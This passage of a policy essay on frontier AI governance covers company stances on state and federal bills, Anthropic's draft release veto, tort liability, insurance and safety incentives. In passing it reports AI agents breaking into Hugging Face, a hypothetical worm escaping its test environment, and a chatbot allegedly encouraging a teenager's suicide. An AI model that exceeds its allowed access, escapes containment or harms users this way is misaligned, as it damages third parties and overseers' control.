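Capture can also make rules too weak. A regulator needs staff who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the companies, used to work for them, or may want to. Who appoints and pays the testers therefore needs careful thought. But the risk of capture is a weak argument for leaving the release decision with the companies, because they have a more direct interest in the result.

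### What companies did when real bills came up

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. No bill to do this was close to passing. Two years later, at another Senate hearing, he said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a similar shift in the federal government, from taking part in safety summits to actively opposing state rules on frontier AI.

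California's SB 1047 came between those two hearings. The bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Developers didn't need approval before a release, but early versions let the state's attorney general sue over poor safety practices before any harm occurred. In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to remove that power and rely on penalties after a disaster. Legislators made most of that change, though the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a dangerous activity. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it wasn't certain.

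OpenAI opposed the amended bill, arguing that it would drive talent out of California and that such rules belonged in federal law. Google and Meta also opposed it, and Meta said it would discourage developers from releasing their models' weights. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, supported it. After Newsom's veto, state legislators shifted their focus from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over the bill (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

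| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | California's transparency law, SB 53 (2025) | Overriding state laws | Election spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Won amendments, then cautiously favourable | Endorsed it before it passed | Opposed a ten-year moratorium in 2025; its 2026 draft would override some safety laws | Gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked California to accept federal or European commitments in place of its own rules | Asked the White House for it in 2025; proposed it again in 2026 | Its president, Greg Brockman, personally helped fund Leading the Future |
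| Google | Opposed | Left the opposition mainly to trade associations | Asked the White House for it in 2025 | Relied more on ordinary lobbying |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step | Lobbied for the moratorium | Put tens of millions into its own political committees |

The dispute over federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state ones, has probably mattered more than any single bill. Pre-emption would spare companies from following fifty sets of rules, but it would also remove the only binding rules on frontier AI in the United States unless Congress replaced them with something better. In June 2025 senators tried to make states choose between federal broadband money and their own AI laws, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing for this moratorium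 on state laws. Amodei publicly opposed it, and the Senate removed it almost unanimously.

Since then, supporters of pre-emption have had to offer more in return. A House draft of June 2026 combined federal rules with a three-year block on state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping pre-emption would do more harm than good. When Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte turned part of the draft into the first FRONTIER Act in July, they narrowed the block to state laws on subjects such as audits and incident reports. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. But Obernolte isn't a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, and a bill without pre-emption may attract few other Republicans.

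Most election money from groups with known backers has gone towards weaker regulation. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic's $20 million went towards stronger regulation. Hashim and colleagues expect AI spending in the 2028 elections to far exceed what the industry spent in 2026.

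It is hard to infer each company's position from these donations. Brockman gave his own money, and OpenAI can say that his politics aren't the company's. But legislators considering a vote for a strict law know that a senior OpenAI executive has helped pay for campaigns against people who voted for one.

### Two versions of Anthropic's veto

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models with aircraft and said that governments should block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet high safety standards. He said Anthropic had earlier preferred transparency laws because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. He had learned from Anthropic's own safety policy that a fixed list of requirements could easily take up 95% of the effort while missing the largest risks. By 2026 he thought the dangers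 were clear enough to regulate directly.

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The veto in the bill was much weaker (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026; Hashim, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026).

| | Amodei's essay, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October |
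|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A government agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects | Private evaluators who register with the Commerce Department but need no licence; companies may pay them |
| Grounds for blocking | "Unacceptable risks" from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research | A foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage |
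| Who decides | The government, with protection against favouritism | A federal court, "without deference" to the department or the evaluators |

The word "imminent" could prevent the government from blocking a dangerous release. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and blocking it would cost $1 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion, so blocking is clearly worthwhile. But a judge could reasonably decide that a harm with a 95% chance of not happening isn't imminent. The FDA could refuse thalidomide because it lacked evidence of safety, whereas under Anthropic's draft a lack of evidence would favour the company.

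Critics found other problems with the bill. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court had to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model on sale. The bill would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The Commerce Department could also never tighten the standards itself.

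Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the July FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated research. But FRONTIER required evaluators to have a licence, and its sponsors introduced it before most of the summer's hacking incidents became public. Anthropic was offering Congress a weaker veto than one already proposed, while legislators were becoming more willing to regulate.

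Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies". In a fuller reply reproduced by Mowshowitz, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft put ideas from Anthropic's June framework into legislative language. He said it didn't include everything the company wanted, partly because Amodei's pacing proposals were so new. He added that the damage thresholds came straight from California law and that it was probably time to look at them again. Cimino also said Anthropic had accepted since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He said the company would revise the wording to leave states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model.

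Cimino defended the court's role. He said courts should guard against abuse of the substantial power to halt a model, but "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared that power to urgent orders over dangerous workplaces or chemicals. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model at once and argue in court afterwards. An evaluator chosen by the company might also be the government's only source of information, which would make the department's case even harder to prove.

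The reply was reasonable on pre-emption but less convincing on the veto. A court can protect a company from abuse of the veto without first requiring proof of imminent catastrophe. Congress could let the Commerce Department block a model for, say, 14 days on reasonable suspicion, and require a judge's approval for anything longer. By November Amodei was asking for legislation with embedded evaluators and speed limits, so Anthropic's public position had moved well beyond its October draft.

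### Why would a company ask for regulation?

Executives may sincerely want rules because they fear the technology and would fall behind if only their company were careful. They may want rules that hurt their rivals. Or they may expect some law to pass and want it to be as mild as possible. Any of these motives can lead them to speak in favour of regulation, but they lead to different behaviour once a bill exists.

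A company that sincerely wants regulation would likely support strict rules even when politicians are hostile to them and silence would be safer. One that wants to handicap its competitors would likely favour duties that burden them more than itself. One that wants the mildest possible rule would likely praise regulation in general, object to most actual bills, and offer a weaker proposal of its own when a stricter one gains support.

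OpenAI's behaviour fits the last description best. Altman supported licensing when no licensing bill was near, the company opposed SB 1047, and its 2026 blueprint combined federal rules with pre-emption. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December Altman and Brockman called for standards to keep people in control of AI. That call would be more persuasive if Brockman hadn't funded a group that attacked the sponsor of a fairly modest law. OpenAI could reasonably reply that fifty sets of state rules would be a bad way to regulate a national industry, but this argument would be more convincing if the company had also backed a strong federal bill.

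Google and Meta look less inconsistent, because neither has asked for much regulation. Meta has opposed strict rules fairly consistently, from SB 1047 to the European Code. Google's record is more mixed. Hassabis, the head of its AI lab, endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, but the company has pushed to override state laws and has not run a comparable public campaign to make a slower pace binding. Perhaps Hassabis and Google's lobbyists want different things.

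Anthropic is the hardest to classify. It endorsed SB 53 and fought the moratorium in 2025, when most of the industry and the White House opposed state regulation, and it paid for campaigns on the same side. This is real evidence of sincerity, but SB 53 mainly required things Anthropic already did, so Anthropic had to change less than some rivals. The October draft looks like an attempt to get a mild rule. It could also reflect fear of an administration that had already punished the company, which Hashim and Mowshowitz both give as part of the explanation. A company can sincerely believe that someone should be able to stop dangerous models and still not trust the current government to do it.

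The capture theory, which holds that large AI companies support regulation mainly to keep out start-ups, has less support here than its popularity suggests. A veto limited to the largest training runs would apply mainly to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few others, and most of these companies have tried to soften such rules. If their main aim were to keep out start-ups, we would expect them to have wanted lower thresholds and more paperwork for everyone.

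Offering companies choices that separate their motives would give better evidence. Congress could ask whether they would support the same veto without pre-emption, which is the main benefit they would get from a mild federal law. It could also ask Anthropic and OpenAI to accept government testing of models used only internally, which should burden the leaders more than their rivals. The SAFE AI Act contains both features, so endorsing its text without amendments that remove them would be strong evidence of sincerity, and continuing to support it after public alarm had faded would be even stronger evidence.

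Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he was glad the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation". He and his colleagues could ask each company to publish every amendment it requests. The public saw Anthropic's draft only because someone leaked it, and comparable documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta might look better or much worse.

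## Would liability, insurance or rewards move companies more than rules?

Congress has not given anyone the power to block a release, but American courts can already use tort law to make a company pay for harm it carelessly causes. Tort law covers new technologies automatically, so an injured person doesn't have to wait for an AI statute. It can also give a voluntary safety promise legal weight that the company never intended.

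### How a promise can become a duty

Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, and anyone who causes harm by failing to take that care is liable for negligence. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts judge reasonable care partly by an industry's own standards and customs.

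Wildeford lists among the advantages of voluntary commitments that they can establish a custom, which can then count against a company that never signed anything. Suppose several AI companies promise to test whether each of their models could help someone make biological weapons, and do so for years, until experts regard the test as good practice. If another company skips the test and its model helps someone make a weapon, the victims' lawyers can point to what the other companies do.

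*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) stresses that American courts ask what is reasonable, not merely what is common, so following industry custom doesn't guarantee protection from liability. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat owner liable for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners didn't supply radios either, but the court held that the whole trade had been too slow to adopt them.

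If customs can become legal duties, companies have a reason to avoid setting high ones. A developer that introduces a month of outside testing gives future plaintiffs a standard to use against it if it later tests for less time. The tugboat case limits this incentive, because an industry can't escape liability simply by keeping its customs low.

Van der Merwe and colleagues worry more that companies will investigate less and write less down, because an internal memo about a danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan calls this especially disturbing for AI because society relies heavily on developers to discover what their models might do.

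In one of the hypothetical cases from 2024, researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents resembles this case. Hugging Face could sue under existing law, but it would have to show that OpenAI was careless and that the break-in caused a loss the law recognises. OpenAI would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen such an event, since AI companies have been warning about it for years.

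### What lawsuits have changed so far

Lawsuits seem to have changed some products. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Their complaint also alleged that the company had squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a model before Google's. Within a week of the suit, OpenAI announced parental controls. Regulators and journalists were also pressing the company, so the suit may not have been the only cause. But the fast response is consistent with studies cited by Ramakrishnan, which found that the risk litigation poses to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it might have to pay.

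Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors, which is 1,500 times the largest fine for a single violation of California's SB 53. The company's insurance did not cover the full amount (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). For harms of this size, liability is already a much stronger incentive than the state transparency laws.

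### Damages larger than the company

Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The table adds the option of doing nothing and shows what each choice would cost if the developer had to pay for any harm, however careful it had been. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

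| Safety programme | Cost of programme | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected loss | Total cost to developer | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 50 | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 25 | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 5 | 205 | 400 |

The developer chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one would be far better for everyone. It ignores $195 billion of the possible damage because it could never pay for that part.

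Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law works better here than a rule that makes developers pay regardless of care, because a careful developer may escape liability. His numbers partly support this. If courts treat the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer can spend 50 on it and owe nothing, which is less than the 60 it would face with the basic one. But if courts require the comprehensive programme, the developer would have to spend 200 to escape liability, so it goes back to the basic one and risks being held liable.

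Liability can influence richer companies more because they have more to lose. With the same programmes and no exemption for careful developers, a developer worth more than $37.5 billion would choose the comprehensive programme. Anthropic had $131 billion in hand when it filed its prospectus, so the threat of liability could influence it even when the potential accident is very large. The threat would be much less effective for a pandemic, which could cost trillions.

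Victims may also be unable to prove what caused their loss. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Cases take years and usually end in a settlement, so courts would be slow to work out what reasonable care means for a technology that changes every few months. The more a company underestimates the danger of its own model, the less the threat of a lawsuit will restrain it.

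A lawsuit could even make a company more reckless. After a disaster, a developer that expects the judgment to ruin it has little to lose while the case is pending. Ramakrishnan points out that it might race to build a more powerful model, hoping to earn enough to survive.

### Proposals to strengthen liability

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil thinks these problems call for stronger liability. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that liability directly addresses the core problem of frontier AI, which is that developers impose risks on people who have no say in them. In his summary for general readers, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he says current law falls short partly because victims have to prove negligence.

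Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages that would make companies pay in advance for some of the risk of harms too large to compensate. In an invented example, a model's failure causes a $10 million accident but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. A court could add $1 billion to the award while the company still had the money. The company's expected payment would then reflect the possible catastrophe as well as the accident. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and the method works only if a smaller accident comes first.

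Ramakrishnan wants legislatures to consider extra damages against a company that loses a lawsuit if it had not used independent evaluators, or had not tried to discover and disclose the harm. He also suggests penalties, and personal liability for directors, if a company causes a catastrophe that it might have prevented with a precaution a comparable developer was already using. This second proposal would change the incentive to keep customary safety standards low, because a company that introduced a better safeguard would put legal pressure on its rivals to copy it.

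He doubts that any of this would be enough. In 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, because highly dangerous abilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought these abilities were emerging and that regulation was urgently needed.

Congress has two proposals on liability. In October 2026 Rep. Lori Trahan announced the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as draft legislation. The SAFE AI Act, also a draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability would suit a case like Hugging Face's well, especially if the victim no longer had to prove carelessness. Making lawsuits easier raises the chance that a company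 will have to pay, but it doesn't raise the maximum amount the company can pay.

OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law also included liability for severe harms, with no blanket protection for companies. The Institute for Security and Technology objected that OpenAI had stated this as a single principle without turning it into a usable standard.

### The suit to halt frontier development

Four nonprofits went to court before a catastrophe happened. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

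The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including building AI that improves itself and developing superintelligence. A day after the filing, no defendant had responded.

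A court order to stop would avoid the main weaknesses of damages, because it could come before the harm and wouldn't depend on what a company can afford. It would also bind five rivals at once, so none would fall behind the others by complying. But Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese developers could carry on. The plaintiffs also have to show that they have lost money or property of their own. California's highest court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it counted the staff time a doctors' association had spent responding to an insurer's policy as such a loss.

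Even if the nonprofits get past that obstacle, a judge may well hesitate to halt the industry while legislators are still debating how to regulate it. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business are now being sued for refusing to stop, in addition to a separate lawsuit over their alleged agreement to slow down.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", along with Anthropic's warning to investors about uninsurable catastrophes. Company lawyers will probably conclude that executives should talk less about danger, which is the reaction Ramakrishnan feared. But securities law discourages silence, since a listed company can get into legal trouble for hiding serious risks from its shareholders.

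### Insurers as inspectors

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect a company, charge more if the safeguards are poor and refuse cover if they are terrible. In the nineteenth century, American boiler insurers sent inspectors into factories to prevent accidents. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a premium due now could influence a company more reliably than a lawsuit that may never come.

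Compulsory insurance could also correct the developer's choice in the table. Suppose a law made the developer buy $50 billion of cover, ten times what the company is worth, and the insurer charged exactly the expected loss. The premium would be $500 million with the basic programme and $50 million with the comprehensive one. The comprehensive programme would cost $190 million more but save $450 million in premiums, so the developer would choose it.

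Insurance gives companies an incentive to reduce risk only if the insurer can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. If it can't, it will charge the same for both. Insurance against hacking is a discouraging precedent. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that this market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means of checking companies' defences that would have let insurers push companies to reduce risk, as well as price it. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents, which would at least give insurers some figures.

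Insurers cover some ordinary AI failures. The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for underperforming AI since 2018, and Lloyd's of London insurers began covering losses from faulty chatbots in 2025. But other insurers are withdrawing cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies.

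Model developers struggle to buy enough insurance. EconoFact notes that OpenAI could not get as much cover as its litigation might require, and that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Insurers could probably absorb one large claim, but they can't afford a mistake by one provider that causes losses everywhere at once, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. Anthropic told investors that insurers might lack the expertise as well as the capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

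A government that required insurance would therefore have to help create it. Van der Merwe and colleagues mention a proposal to require insurance for catastrophic harm from releasing model weights, citing the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a precedent. Under that law, American nuclear operators buy private insurance for each reactor, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator has to contribute. The combined fund is about $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at that amount.

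A similar pool for AI would give each frontier company a financial reason to watch the others, much as the nuclear operators' institute does. But $16 billion would cover only 8% of the damage in Ramakrishnan's example. A limit on liability would also bring back the original problem, since companies would have little reason to care about damage above the limit.

### Paying companies to be safer

Governments could also reward safety. Arbel (2026) argues in *Catalytic Regulation* that American politicians who oppose restrictions on AI might still support rewards, and gives precedents from other industries.

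| Reward | Precedent | Main difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit for safety research | A 1983 law encouraged companies to develop hundreds of drugs for rare diseases | A company can claim credit for work it would have done anyway |
| Tax credit for customers who buy certified models | Credits for efficient appliances led foreign manufacturers to redesign their products | Nobody can yet certify that a model won't deceive its users |
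| Preference in government purchasing | Federal money sped up Covid-19 vaccines | Agencies may want fewer restrictions on a model |
| Public awards | The Baldrige award led firms to improve their processes | Companies that were already careful may win |

A credit has to be large to change an expensive decision. In the earlier example, if the government paid 25% of the cost of any safety programme, the developer would still choose the basic one. It would choose the advanced one only if that share were more than 37.5%. An ordinary tax credit would do little for a company that owes no tax, and Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026.

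Arbel replies that the largest companies have the money for safety but need a reason to spend more on it. He notes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, then gave it 1% to 2%. A credit tied to the computing power a safety team actually used might have narrowed that gap.

Arbel is too confident about awards. He cites a federal workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages, but the programme admits only workplaces with good records, so much of the difference probably existed before they joined. The chemical firms in Responsible Care gained respectability from membership while cutting their emissions more slowly than other firms, which suggests that companies can fake prestige more easily than Arbel thinks.

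No government appears to have tried these rewards on frontier developers as a way to reduce catastrophic risk, so all the evidence comes from other industries. The federal ban on Anthropic's models, imposed in its dispute with the Pentagon, is the clearest use of government purchasing power in frontier AI so far, and it worked against a company's safety limits. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government's actions were retaliatory and violated the company's right to free speech, although an appeals panel later upheld the supply-chain designation.

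That dispute shows how purchasing rewards could be misused. A president who dislikes a company's restrictions could withdraw the government's preference for buying safe models, or use it to demand different behaviour. Clear legal criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this risk, as they would for a release veto.

### Legal protection in return for audits

Companies might value protection from lawsuits more than a tax credit. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability when customers misuse their models. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed a similar scheme but did not pass that year.

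Protection from lawsuits in return for certification is attractive to companies because it turns an uncertain threat into an immediate benefit. A developer that expected misuse lawsuits to cost it $300 million would gladly spend $50 million on meeting a certifier's standards. But it would also look for the certifier with the easiest standards, and victims would lose their claims even if the audit had been poor. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that protected companies have less reason to exceed the standard, which could freeze safety practices while the field is still learning what works.

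Ramakrishnan's proposal to impose extra damages on companies without independent evaluators would encourage audits while leaving victims free to sue. Companies would surely prefer Ball's version. A compromise might still make an audited company compensate the people it hurt, but protect it from punitive damages unless it had hidden anything from the auditor.
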